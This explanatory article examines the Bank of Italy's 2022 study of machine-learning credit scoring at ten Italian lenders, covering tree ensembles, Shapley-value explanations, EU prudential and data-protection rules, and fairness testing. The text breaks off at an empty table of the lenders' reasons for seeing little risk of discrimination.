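# The Bank of Italy's 2022 study of artificial intelligence in credit scoring

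## What is the study, and how was it carried out?

Credit scoring means estimating how likely a borrower is to default. Banks and finance companies use the estimate to decide whether to grant a loan, what interest to charge and which existing loans to watch. For decades, most of them have calculated it with fairly simple statistical formulas. In October 2022 the Bank of Italy, the country's central bank, which also supervises lenders, published a study of firms that had begun to use machine learning instead. Machine learning models use past loans to learn which facts about a borrower predict default, and how. *Intelligenza artificiale nel credit scoring* ("Artificial intelligence in credit scoring"; Bonaccorsi di Patti, Calabresi and colleagues, 2022) describes 38 such models that ten Italian lenders had built or were building, and the controls around them.

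The paper is number 721 in the Bank's series of occasional papers, *Questioni di Economia e Finanza*, and is about fifty pages long, in Italian. All twelve authors worked at the Bank: four in banking supervision, three in economics and statistics, three in consumer protection and two in IT. The paper accordingly covers algorithms, prudential rules, privacy law and the economics of discrimination. Under the series' standing notice, papers express only their authors' opinions and do not commit the Bank. The study is therefore staff research and does not bind lenders, although Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists it as an adopted "testing requirement".

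Supervisors have good reason to care how lenders score borrowers. A model that ranks borrowers wrongly leads a bank to refuse people who would have repaid, lend to people who will not, and misprice its loans. Across a banking system, these errors misallocate credit. A model can also unintentionally disadvantage a social group, for example when a postcode stands in for ethnic origin. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues wanted to know whether machine learning makes these faults more likely, whether lenders were aware of the risk, and how hard it is for a lender to check for them when it cannot easily reconstruct how the model reached a score.

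Bianco (2022) opened the paper's presentation on 12 October with a speech of the same title, *Intelligenza artificiale nel credit scoring*. Bianco said that machine learning might let lenders assess people with little credit history at low cost, but that poorly governed models might deny others access to finance. The EU's draft AI regulation, then under negotiation, treated the scoring of individuals as a high-risk use and would give supervisors new duties. Bianco argued that limited experience with the technology in lending called for caution and constant dialogue between supervisors and the market. The survey of ten lenders was part of that dialogue.

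### From the logistic model to tree ensembles

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces quantitative scoring of consumers back to 1941 and reports that logistic regression had become the industry's default method by the 1990s. Machine learning is now challenging logistic regression, which is still the default in regulated retail lending.

Logistic regression works on the odds of default, that is, the probability of default p divided by the probability of repayment. It sets the logarithm of the odds equal to a weighted sum of facts about the borrower:

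ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a fact, such as the number of late payments in the past year, and each b is a weight that the analyst estimates from past loans. If the weight on late payments is 0.7, each further late payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, or about two. For a borrower with a 4 per cent chance of default, or odds of 1 to 24, one more late payment raises the odds to 1 to 12, a chance of just under 8 per cent. A loan officer can explain this effect to a customer, and a supervisor can check whether it makes sense.

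According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), this simple model has a limited ability to capture complex patterns. In the example, a late payment doubles the odds whether it is the first or the fifth, and whether the borrower has a year's cash in the bank or none. An analyst can add terms to correct this, but has to identify them first. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues write that in the traditional approach, economic theory generally guides the choice of variables and the shape of their relation to default. A machine-learning algorithm, by contrast, selects the variables automatically and can pick up nonlinear relations, including some with no obvious economic meaning.

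Most of the models in the survey predicted default using decision trees. A tree sorts past borrowers into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits, and the default rate in each final group becomes the prediction for any new borrower who falls into it. A single tree is crude, and small changes in the data can change it a lot. A random forest therefore grows many trees, each from a different portion of the data, and averages their predictions.

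| Tree | The firm's path through the tree | Default rate in the final group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A late payment in the past year; debts above 70% of assets | 14% |
| 2 | Cash for less than 30 days; in business for over ten years | 6% |
| 3 | Debts above 70% of assets; sales not falling | 7% |

The forest's prediction is the average, 9 per cent. Because the trees use different portions of the data, their errors partly cancel out. Forests used in practice commonly have hundreds of trees.

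Gradient boosting also combines trees, but grows them one after another. It starts from a rough guess, such as the average default rate for all borrowers. The first tree corrects that guess, perhaps by raising the estimate for firms with late payments. If that correction is too large for firms with plenty of cash, the second tree partly reverses it for them. Each later tree corrects the errors that remain. The final score is the starting guess plus all the corrections, whereas a random forest averages complete predictions. Both methods are tree ensembles, which accounted for about 90 per cent of the methods that the ten lenders reported.

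The Bank's researchers already knew the technique well. Mirko Moscatelli, one of the study's twelve authors, also co-wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cascarino, Moscatelli and Parlapiano, 2022), which compared a random forest with a logistic model on Italian non-financial firms. The logistic model relied mainly on distress signals from a few indicators with an almost linear link to insolvency. The random forest used the available information more broadly and gave more weight to indicators with a nonlinear link to default.

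### Accuracy and explanation

Lenders adopt these models because they expect better predictions, but the share of predictions that are correct can be misleading. If three borrowers in a hundred default, a model that predicts no defaults is right 97 per cent of the time but useless. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) adds that a missed default costs a lender far more than a false alarm. Researchers therefore tend to report the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

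Tree ensembles usually do better on measures of this kind than traditional statistical models. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of the literature by Alonso and Carbó, which put the improvement mostly between 2 and 10 percentage points. A lender's gain depends a good deal on its data, as earlier Bank of Italy research had shown. *Corporate default forecasting with machine learning* (Moscatelli, Narizzano and colleagues, 2019) found substantial gains when the models had only limited information, such as firms' financial indicators. The gains shrank once the researchers added good data on borrowers' credit behaviour from the national credit register, and became negligible when the dataset was small.

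Newer tests have had similar results. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, with logistic regression on six loan datasets. When 15 per cent of the loans were defaults, CatBoost's AUC was 0.770 and the logistic model's was 0.716. When the researchers removed defaults until they made up only one loan in 400, the logistic model did slightly better, at 0.689 to 0.683. A bank with few defaults to learn from may therefore gain little from boosting. Methods have also improved since 2022. In the paper's main comparison, across 14 datasets, a model pretrained on large numbers of other tables averaged 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost.

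More accurate models are expected to be harder to explain. A person can read one decision tree from top to bottom, but nobody can read five hundred at once and say why a firm scored 9 per cent. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues present this as a general tendency across types of model, with the single decision tree near the explainable end and the neural network near the accurate end. They add that techniques for explaining a finished model can ease the conflict. The difficulty has practical consequences for supervisors because, as Cascarino and colleagues point out, an estimated probability is hard to audit against what an expert knows about a borrower when nobody can link it to the borrower's characteristics.

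Researchers disagree about how firm the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews both positions, including a test on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles predicted better than readable models, but by a limited margin. In credit risk, Baesens and colleagues cite several studies in which models designed to be readable lost little or no accuracy. The trade-off seems to be more a tendency than a law, and a lender that cites it should have measured it on its own loans. This matters for the survey because the lenders said they had chosen tree ensembles partly for their balance between accuracy and explainability.

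### Ten lenders, 38 models

The study has two parts. Chapters 2 to 5 review the techniques, how models go wrong, and the law. The authors found no prudential rules that were written specifically for machine learning or that forbid it. They judged that the general requirements on governance and risk control should contain a large part of the risk if lenders applied them fully. Chapter 6 covers what lenders were doing in practice.

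For that chapter, the Bank's staff selected ten supervised lenders, which they do not name. The group included banks and non-banks of different sizes and lines of business. Each lender answered a questionnaire and met individually with the staff. The questions covered the data used in each model, the reasons for choosing it (rated from 1, superfluous, to 5, indispensable), bias, explanation, monitoring, outsourcing and what customers were told. The lenders reported 38 models in total.

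The questionnaire alone would have given a more flattering picture of the lenders' efforts to prevent bias. They reported safeguards at the data stage for more than nine models in ten, but the meetings revealed that many had adopted these methods for other purposes, such as filling in missing values to improve accuracy, and had not been thinking about bias.

The staff chose lenders that, according to the information the staff had, were already testing, developing or using machine learning in lending. The survey therefore cannot measure how common such models were in Italy. The paper states that their use was growing but not yet widespread. That may well have been true, but the ten lenders are no evidence that use was limited. A census would provide such evidence, and the Bank had the means to run one. Its *Indagine fintech nel sistema finanziario italiano* (2021) covered the whole banking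 system, with 59 banking groups and 53 independent banks, plus 51 non-bank firms.

The selection helps for other purposes. If the firms that the supervisor regarded as active in machine learning all lacked a particular control, the gap would be hard to explain by saying that the sample included lenders with no interest in the technology.

Most of the paper's percentages are shares of models, and it gives no breakdown of models by lender. Each of the 38 models represents 2.6 percentage points, so a lender with eight models, if there was one, would account for 21 per cent of the total, and its practices would look like a market-wide pattern. About a third of the models served retail customers, so percentages of retail models rest on roughly thirteen cases. Only 61 per cent of the models were in use, while 13 per cent were in testing and 26 per cent were still under study or development. Some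 figures therefore combine current practice with plans. For example, the paper counts models for which a lender had adopted a definition of fairness together with those for which it intended to.

All of this is the lenders' own account. The paper reports no tests by the Bank's staff on the models or on loan data. Accuracy was the benefit the lenders valued most, but those that gave figures for it used different indicators, so their figures are not directly comparable. The lenders were also talking to their supervisor, so they had a motive to describe their controls generously. Their admissions that a control was missing therefore deserve more trust than their assurances that one was in place.

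The paper does not give the dates of the interviews. It refers to models in use "at the time of the interviews" and cites work from as late as 2022, so the figures describe some point before October of that year, but it is unclear how long before.

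## What did the lenders build, and how did they control it?

The ten lenders used machine learning mainly to help decide whether to grant loans, and more often for companies than for individuals. The table gives the shares that Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues report and the approximate number of models each share represents.

| Grouping | Category | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Granting loans | 58% | 22 |
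| | Monitoring existing loans | 26% | 10 |
| | Other | 16% | 6 |
| Stage | In use | 61% | 23 |
| | In testing | 13% | 5 |
| | Under study or development | 26% | 10 |
| Customers | Companies | two thirds | 25 |
| | Retail customers | one third | 13 |

The "other" models helped set loan prices, calculate write-downs or recover debts, or served internal control departments. Lenders had developed six of the 38 for use in calculating capital requirements, the minimum amount of its own funds that a bank must hold against losses.

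Of the 22 models for granting loans, 11 served retail customers. Five of those were in use, and they are the survey's only evidence on live lending to individuals. Nearly all the models still under study or development were also for granting loans. Lenders were further along with models for monitoring loans, where a wrong score does not lead them to reject an applicant.

In nearly every case the model supplied a score and an analyst made the final decision. The two exceptions were a lender that brought in a person only if the customer disputed the outcome, and another that was developing a fully automated process for very small instant loans. Some lenders planned to reduce human involvement once they had finished testing and gained some experience, for example by automatically approving a loan when the model's assessment was positive. The paper gives no figures on how often analysts overruled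 a score, so it is unclear how much of a check they provided.

### Data

The models used an average of four data sources each, ranging from one to twelve. Most of the data were structured financial figures, such as balance-sheet ratios, which lenders already held or bought from analytics firms. About a third of the models also used non-financial information. This covered social and demographic details for retail customers and, for companies, their line of business or links with other firms.

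The main departure from traditional scoring was the use of current-account movements. Five of the ten lenders used them, sometimes through open banking, which gives a lender access to a customer's accounts at other banks with the customer's consent. *Machine Learning for Credit risk* (Di Biasi, Gnutti and colleagues, 2022), written partly by staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the credit bureau CRIF, shows why these data appeal to banks. It describes how a large bank rebuilt its model for about 500,000 small businesses, adding account transactions, card data, receipts from payment terminals and sentiment gathered from web pages. The score based on transactions held steady through 2019 and worsened quickly during the Covid-19 lockdown, months before a firm's annual accounts would have shown the shock.

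Lenders in the survey made little use of text. Some used machine learning to classify the descriptions attached to bank transfers, for example as rent or wages. Only two had tried data from the web or social media. One had run a few experiments and seemed unlikely to continue. The other had built a module that processed online reviews of companies to refine its ratings. The module's accuracy was low, but the lender expected it to improve as more reviews became available.

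The Bank of Italy's own researchers had also found that text added little. The Bank rates companies using a system called ICAS, because commercial banks can pledge company loans as collateral when they borrow from the central bank. Gariano and Viggiano (2022), in *Press news and social media in credit risk assessment*, built two indicators of sentiment from news articles and Twitter messages. Both separated risky firms from safe ones well but improved the ICAS model only slightly, presumably because much of the bad news already showed in the firms' financial and credit data. News articles worked better than Twitter messages.

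The 2022 survey records no lender using large language models, which have since made text much easier to process. The Bank returned to the subject on 16 September 2026, when it published *Analisi del sentiment mediante modelli linguistici di grandi dimensioni*. *Analisi del sentiment* covers the use of these models in sentiment analysis for assessing credit risk. Compagnoni (2026) proposed another use for them in Italian banking, in slides for a banking conference. Machine learning would predict default from customers' spending, and language models would interpret the results and automate reports.

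### Techniques and accuracy

Lenders generally chose a model from among two to five classes. They gave most weight to accuracy, especially for granting loans. For monitoring, they also considered stable performance over time indispensable. More than 95 per cent of the models used supervised learning, in which developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes. The rest used clustering, alone or with other methods, to group similar borrowers without reference to whether they had defaulted. Tree ensembles dominated, and only two lenders had built neural networks, both for granting loans. No lender used automated reasoning, in which experts write lending rules in formal logic for a computer to apply.

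Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues conclude that lenders had settled on a few techniques that were cheap to implement and becoming market standards. Standard and open-source software packages typically include tree ensembles, so a lender could try one at little cost.

The lenders said machine learning had made their predictions appreciably more accurate. The gains, though measured in different ways, were in line with academic research, according to the Bank of Italy's study. That research is now dated. The Alonso and Carbó survey, which reported a typical gain of 2 to 10 percentage points, and the journal version of the study by Moscatelli and colleagues both appeared in 2020.

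The gain attributed to machine learning depends on what the new model is compared with. For the small-business model that Di Biasi and colleagues describe, the bank measured the effect of each change separately, using the accuracy ratio (twice the AUC, minus one), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. New data processed by traditional methods raised the ratio by 5 per cent, and applying machine learning to the same data raised it by a further 5 per cent. Using machine learning to combine the model's modules as well would have added 1 per cent, but the bank was satisfied with the earlier gains and left that step out.

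About half of the improvement therefore came from better data. A lender that replaces an old scorecard with a tree ensemble and adds account data at the same time will overstate the algorithm's contribution if it compares only the old and new models. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues do not report which comparison each lender made.

A recent test on Italian companies supports the lenders' preference for tree-based models. Columba, Cugliari and Di Virgilio (2026), in *Credit Risk Assessment with Stacked Machine Learning*, compared the statistical model in ICAS with several machine-learning models. They used more than 2.5 million observations from 2014 to 2023, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, separated risky firms from safe ones better than the existing model. The tree-based methods, random forests and gradient boosting,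 did better still, as did a model that took the predictions of all three methods as inputs.

Even so, Columba and colleagues do not recommend replacing the traditional model, because the alternatives are too hard to interpret. They propose using machine learning alongside it. Where the two models rate a firm differently, explanation techniques can help an analyst see which factors account for the difference. This is more cautious than giving the analyst a single machine-learning score, because differences between the ratings show which cases need a closer look.

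### Monitoring, retraining and outsourcing

All ten lenders had set up, or planned to set up, a process for monitoring their models and reporting on them. The reports covered accuracy for 97 per cent of models (about 37), the stability of estimates over time for 74 per cent (about 28), and the quality and integrity of the input data for just over half.

The gap in data checks matters because it takes time to learn whether a model's predictions were accurate. Suppose a model predicts default within a year, and a data supplier starts to record missing incomes as zero. The model will immediately score some customers as if they had no income. A check on the incoming data could reveal the change the same day, but a report on accuracy may not show the damage until customers have had time to default. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues warn that without data checks, lenders may miss changes in the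 data that require retraining the model.

Lenders retrained about 25 of the models semi-automatically, with some human supervision, and about 11 manually. One lender updated two models without any human intervention. It said monthly retraining made them more accurate. It was not concerned that successive versions might score the same borrower differently, because it used the models only to monitor existing loans. That reasoning would not apply to models used to grant loans, because two identical applicants could receive different answers a month apart.

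Many lenders lacked the skills to develop, maintain and control the models on their own. External staff worked with the lender's own staff on 47 per cent of the models (about 18), and outsiders alone developed 8 per cent (about three). In some cases of full outsourcing, an outside company had built the model independently and sent the lender only the final score. The study also found "double outsourcing", in which the supplier sold scores from a model it had developed with another firm. Such a lender has to go through two companies to find out why a score changed. The study argues that lenders must keep full control of outsourced models, particularly of performance monitoring, checks for bias, retraining and what they tell customers.

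The lenders' staff who used the scores had medium or high involvement in designing 82 per cent of the models, and a medium to high understanding of the assumptions behind 76 per cent. But their general knowledge of AI techniques was medium to low. A loan officer may well know which data a model uses and what it is meant to predict, but would need some grasp of the technique to recognise when its output is unreliable. The staff's limited knowledge of AI therefore weakens the safeguard of leaving the final decision to an analyst.

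The lenders saw many benefits in AI and few risks beyond those of traditional methods. Besides better accuracy, they generally valued alternative data, more efficient processes and the chance to lend to more people. Among the nine lenders that rated the risks of models for granting loans, five considered operational risk, such as losses from faulty systems or processes, relevant or very relevant. Two of the four lenders that rated monitoring models said the same. In most cases lenders thought legal, reputational and IT security risks mattered little or not at all. The paper's review of the technology, however, identifies legal and reputational risk as a consequence of using opaque models to select customers.

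### Do the existing rules contain the risk?

According to the study, the existing prudential rules should work, provided that lenders apply them fully. The most general rules are in the Bank of Italy's supervisory circulars, which require effective governance, internal controls and risk management. Lenders must also assess borrowers with a scoring or rating system. The system must give detailed indications of the customer's reliability, but the circulars set no technical requirements for it.

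The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common standards for banking supervision, sets out more specific provisions in its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020). These guidelines are still in force. The Bank of Italy adopted them as supervisory guidance through its *Nota n. 13 del 20 luglio 2021* (2021), and lenders are expected to make every effort to comply.

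Under paragraph 53, which covers new technology in granting credit, a bank should make sure that a model suits its purpose, monitor its performance continuously and correct problems promptly. If using the model requires explanations, the bank should consider developing an interpretable one. None of the ten lenders reported building a model that was interpretable by design. *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting*, in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, reproduces some of paragraph 53's wording.

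Paragraphs 54 and 55 cover automated models, and the Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* gives their text in English. Banks should understand and document the model's method, data, assumptions and limitations. They also need procedures for the matters in the table, which compares several of the requirements with the survey's results.

| Requirement in the guidelines | What the lenders reported |
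|---|---|
| Detect and prevent bias | No technique against historical bias in any model for granting or monitoring |
| Ensure the quality of input data | Regular reports on data quality for just over half of the models |
| Assess the quality of outputs regularly | Reports on accuracy for 97% of models and on stability for 74% |
| Allow staff to override the model and escalate cases | An analyst took the final decision in nearly all cases |
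| Understand the model and its limitations | Frequent shortages of in-house skills; users' knowledge of AI medium to low |

Lenders followed the guidelines most closely on controls that traditional credit models also need, and were weakest on bias. The guidelines ask for policies to detect and prevent bias but do not prescribe a method, so banks have considerable discretion to decide what is sufficient.

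Much stricter rules apply when a bank uses a model to calculate its capital requirements. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach in the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank may use its own estimates of default risk in this calculation if the supervisor approves the model. The rules are detailed because a model that underestimates risk would leave the bank with too little capital.

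Article 174 requires a process for checking that the data entering a model are accurate, complete and appropriate. The data used to build the model must also represent the bank's actual borrowers, and staff must review its results to find and limit errors. Article 175 requires the bank to document the model's theory, assumptions, mathematical basis and data sources, even if an outside supplier withholds that information as proprietary. A bank could hardly meet that standard if it received only a finished score through double outsourcing.

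Article 179 is the hardest for machine-learning models to satisfy. It requires estimates to be plausible and intuitive, and to be based on the factors that drive risk. A tree ensemble can find relations with no obvious economic meaning, and a bank must then show that they make sense. The bank in the study by Di Biasi and colleagues did this with techniques for explaining individual predictions. It also ran a logistic regression on the same data as a benchmark, hired specialists and developed a separate validation process for the machine-learning component. The European Central Bank validated the model in May 2021, and the bank then used it to calculate capital. Di Biasi and colleagues selected successful projects, so the case shows that approval was possible but not how often banks failed to obtain it.

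Some banks want ratings that reflect average conditions over the whole economic cycle, so that their capital requirements do not jump in a recession. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues note that machine-learning models tend to react more to current conditions, possibly without the bank noticing. Transaction data reflected the lockdown quickly, which is useful in a system for spotting trouble early, but the same sensitivity in a capital model may conflict with the bank's chosen approach.

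These rules may have discouraged banks from using machine learning in capital models. The EBA's *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021) reported that banks already used machine learning for credit approval but had been slower to use it in capital models, mainly because of its complexity. The EBA's *Follow up report on machine learning for IRB models* (2023) found the same pattern and attributed it partly to doubts about whether machine learning could meet the requirements. Most banks with internal models still relied on forms of regression.

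The strictest rules therefore applied where lenders used machine learning least. In the survey, at most the six models intended for capital purposes would have to satisfy them. The study suggests that the capital rules can guide good practice for the other 32 models, but lenders don't have to follow them for those.

Most of the rules for those other models come from the EBA guidelines, but according to a footnote in the study, the section on automated models applies only to banks, not to non-bank finance companies. This is probably because of the guidelines' legal basis. The EBA's *Relazione finale sugli orientamenti in materia di concessione e monitoraggio dei prestiti* explains that the guidelines' provisions on governance and credit risk derive from the EU directive on the supervision of banks, while those on consumers' creditworthiness derive from the directive on mortgage credit. A finance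 company that scores customers with the same tree ensemble as a bank is therefore subject only to the general rules on governance and controls.

The paper's claim is plausible for banks and for faults such as inaccurate or unstable predictions, which the rules address directly and most lenders were already monitoring. It is less convincing for bias and for non-banks. The paper does not state whether the lenders that lacked controls were banks, so readers cannot tell whether those lenders failed to follow the guidelines or the guidelines did not require the controls.

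## Could the lenders explain their models and detect discrimination?

To tell whether a model disadvantages a group, a lender first has to know which facts about borrowers drive the scores. Tree ensembles do not show this directly, so lenders apply a separate technique, called post hoc explanation, to the finished model.

The lenders' most common choice for explaining their models was the Shapley value. In game theory, where it originated, it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. In credit scoring, it measures how much each input contributed to the difference between one borrower's predicted risk and the average prediction.

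### How Shapley values work

Suppose a model uses only income and overdrafts, and gives these predictions for one applicant:

| Inputs used | Predicted default |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Income alone | 7% |
| Overdrafts alone | 10% |
| Both | 15% |

Income adds 3 points if it comes first (from 4 to 7) and 5 if it comes after overdrafts (from 10 to 15). Its Shapley value is the average, 4 points. Overdrafts add 6 points if they come first and 8 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 7 points. The two values add up to 11 points, the difference between 4 and 15 per cent.

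With n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is the average over all n! possible orders:

φⱼ = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(inputs before j, and j) − v(inputs before j)]

Here v is the prediction from a given set of inputs. A model's inputs, if there are 24, can be ordered in about 6 × 10²³ ways, too many to work through, so programs estimate the average from a sample of them.

Cascarino and colleagues describe one way to do this for a model that rates firms. To examine a firm, the program picks a second firm at random and builds an artificial one by mixing the two firms' inputs. It then runs the model on the artificial firm twice, once with the examined firm's value for the input of interest and once with the second firm's value. The difference between the two results is one estimate of that input's contribution, and the program averages many such estimates.

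Some of these artificial firms may be implausible, such as one with hardly any debt and a huge interest bill. The explanation then rests partly on predictions for firms that could not exist. Shapley values also describe only the model. In the example, overdrafts raised the score by 7 points, but this does not show that overdrafts cause default.

### What the lenders used

Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues found that lenders applied post hoc explanation to 92 per cent of their models (about 35). Some used more than one technique.

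| Technique | What it shows | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | How much each input raised or lowered one borrower's score | 71% |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each input overall | 39% |
| Partial dependence plot | How the average prediction changes as one input varies | 19% |
| LIME | Which inputs matter for one borrower, using a simple model that imitates the complex one for similar cases | 6% |

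According to the caption of the paper's chart, these are shares of the models with post hoc explanation, not of all 38. If so, Shapley values were used for about 65 per cent of all models. The techniques are available ready-made for programming languages such as Python and R, which probably helped to make them popular.

Cascarino and colleagues at the Bank had used such techniques to explain a random forest. They trained the model on 24 indicators for Italian firms, drawn from balance sheets and the national credit register, to predict which firms would have more than 5 per cent of their bank credit classed as non-performing. To measure an indicator's importance, they shuffled its values randomly among the firms and recorded how much worse the predictions became.

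The most important indicators measured what share of its available credit a firm had already drawn. They mattered more than balance-sheet indicators in every period. A credit analyst would find this plausible, because a firm that has used up its credit lines has little left to absorb a shock.

The ranking of the other indicators was less stable. Cascarino and colleagues found that, between 2009 and 2019, liquidity and debt indicators became more important when financial conditions worsened. In their slides, however, they report that balance-sheet indicators as a group mattered more outside crises. Either way, if a lender explains its model only during development, that explanation may be outdated a few years later.

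The same work gives some support to the lenders' preference for Shapley values. The researchers tried LIME but discarded it, and used Shapley values to explain predictions for individual firms. Instead of partial dependence plots, which can mislead when inputs are correlated, they used a method that compares firms only over small changes in an indicator.

### Customers' right to an explanation

The lenders produced these explanations for their own staff. Developers received them for 84 per cent of models, users for 79 per cent, internal validators for 68 per cent and top management for 61 per cent. No lender named customers as recipients. When customers asked how a model had reached its result, lenders generally told them little.

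In their defence, the lenders said that in many cases the model only made a proposal, which an analyst then assessed along with other information. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If an analyst really makes the decision, a lender can argue that neither provision applies. The GDPR protects individuals, not companies, so the dispute mainly concerns the thirteen or so retail models.

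Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have since weakened the defence. In the first, SCHUFA Holding (C-634/21), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked the bureau what data it held. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

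On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. In this case, the bank normally refused applicants with poor scores. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have a duty to disclose information it didn't have, and the bureau that had it would have no such duty. Italian lenders that bought finished scores from outside suppliers were in much the same position as the bank.

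The ruling does not make every score an automated decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. An analyst who regularly departs from the score would meet that test, but one who just approves it would not. Without figures on how often analysts overruled the models, it is unclear which lenders could still use the defence.

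The second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the credit check had used the personal data to reach its result. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

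Shapley values provide only part of such an explanation. A lender could use them to tell the applicant in the example that overdrafts counted for more than income. To say whether a smaller overdraft would have led to approval, the lender would have to run the model again with different data. The lenders had the tools to do this but lacked a process for giving customers the results.

Italy's new consumer credit law, *Decreto legislativo 31 dicembre 2025, n. 212* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026), goes further than the rulings. It covers assessments based "even only in part" on automated processing of personal data, so an analyst's involvement no longer removes the right to an explanation. Consumers may ask for a clear account of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. They may also give their own view and request a review.

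Lenders must tell consumers about these rights before the processing begins. After refusing credit, they must say whether the decision was based on automated processing and explain how to request a review. A lender that uses an outside company's score must obtain the information it needs for the explanation.

The new rights apply to consumer credit of up to €100,000, not to mortgages. For mortgages, the decree removes an existing duty to tell rejected applicants that the decision was based on automated processing, although these applicants keep their rights under the GDPR.

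The new duties on creditworthiness are also not yet in effect. The decree entered into force on 10 January 2026, but lenders have until the later of 20 November 2026 and 90 days after the Bank of Italy's implementing rules take effect to comply. Those rules have to complete the general framework, which CICR, a ministerial committee on credit, amended in its *Decreto 9 luglio 2026* (2026). According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Credito consumo*, a news agency report of 21 November 2026, the Bank had not yet opened a consultation on its rules and aimed to finish them by spring. Lenders will therefore probably have to comply from mid-2027.

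### Three definitions of fairness

An explanation can show that a model relies on postcodes, but not whether postcodes stand in for ethnic origin. To determine that, a lender needs a definition of fairness and a way to test it. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues describe three common definitions.

Fairness through unawareness means removing sensitive attributes, such as sex, from the data. Statistical parity means that the model approves the same share of applicants from each group, such as women and men. Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals, and means that a woman would get the same decision if she were a man. A proper test must also change anything that her sex would have affected, such as her employment history, so the lender needs a theory of how sex affects the other inputs.

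An invented example shows the weakness of unawareness. A lender removes sex from its data and approves anyone who has been employed for at least five years. Among 100 men and 100 women who apply, 80 men and 50 women qualify, because more of the women have taken time out to care for children. The rule satisfies unawareness but violates statistical parity, since the approval rates differ by 30 percentage points. Length of employment is a proxy variable that partly stands in for sex.

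The gap proves that removing sex did not make the outcomes equal, but not that the rule is unjustified or unlawful. The lender has a reason for the rule if people with shorter employment default much more often. If they repay just as well, the rule excludes good borrowers, and more of them are women. The lender would also need to know whether another rule could predict default as well with a smaller gap.

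The lender could close the gap by approving 30 more women with less than five years' employment, but it would then be refusing men with the same record. It would also have to use the applicants' sex, which the unawareness definition of fairness rules out. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues note that adopting one definition typically means violating the others, so a lender has to choose one for each use.

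Past decisions make the problem harder to detect. The lender never learns whether the 50 women it refused would have repaid, so they are missing from the repayment data when it retrains its model. This is historical bias, and it can reinforce itself because each new model is trained on data shaped by the previous one's decisions. One remedy is to give more weight to under-represented borrowers in the training data.

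### What the lenders did about discrimination

Lenders had adopted a definition of fairness, or planned to, for 46 per cent of their models. The share was 61 per cent for retail models (about eight of thirteen) and 37 per cent for corporate ones. In every case, the definition was fairness through unawareness. None of the models for granting or monitoring loans corrected for historical bias. When choosing between types of model, lenders generally gave little importance to the absence of discriminatory mechanisms.

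Some lenders kept some potentially sensitive attributes. They kept age, for example, because traditional models also used it, and described the effect as justifiable "differentiated treatment". They may be right if age helps to predict default, but its long use is not evidence that it does. The distinction between discrimination and justified differences in treatment will matter more under the new consumer credit law, which prohibits discriminatory conditions on the grounds listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and sex, but allows different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

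Only one lender had a structured policy on discrimination, which drew on advice from an internal compliance committee. Only one periodically checked a model's fairness, using counterfactual analysis but no formal procedure. The paper does not describe the analysis. If the lender changed only the applicant's sex in a model that did not use sex, the score could not change, and the test would miss any variable that acted as a proxy for sex.

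Two lenders did the opposite of unawareness and used sensitive attributes to select the training data for models aimed at particular social groups. They did this to extend credit to people who appear so rarely in credit data that lenders usually exclude them.

Some models for retail loans used customers' spending habits, including what they spent on culture, charity and medical care. The lenders said this was not behavioural profiling because the information was "financial data", and the models gave it little weight. But the GDPR defines profiling by its purpose, and credit scoring fits the definition, which covers any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

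Medical spending is also a problem because it can reveal something about a customer's health. The GDPR gives health data special protection, and the new law bars lenders from using health data or data from social networks to assess creditworthiness for consumer loans. The new law does not mention medical payments in a bank statement, so lenders will have to decide whether their models can still use them.

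One model used how customers navigated the lender's website, and how long they spent there, to help set the maximum interest rate the lender could charge them. It started from a rate consistent with the customer's credit risk, so two customers with the same risk could face different maximum rates because they browsed differently. If browsing behaviour varies with age or education, some groups could pay higher interest rates than others even if they defaulted at the same rate. A test of approvals alone would not detect this.

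The lenders saw little real risk of discrimination and most often gave three reasons:

| Lenders' reason | Weakness |
|---|---|
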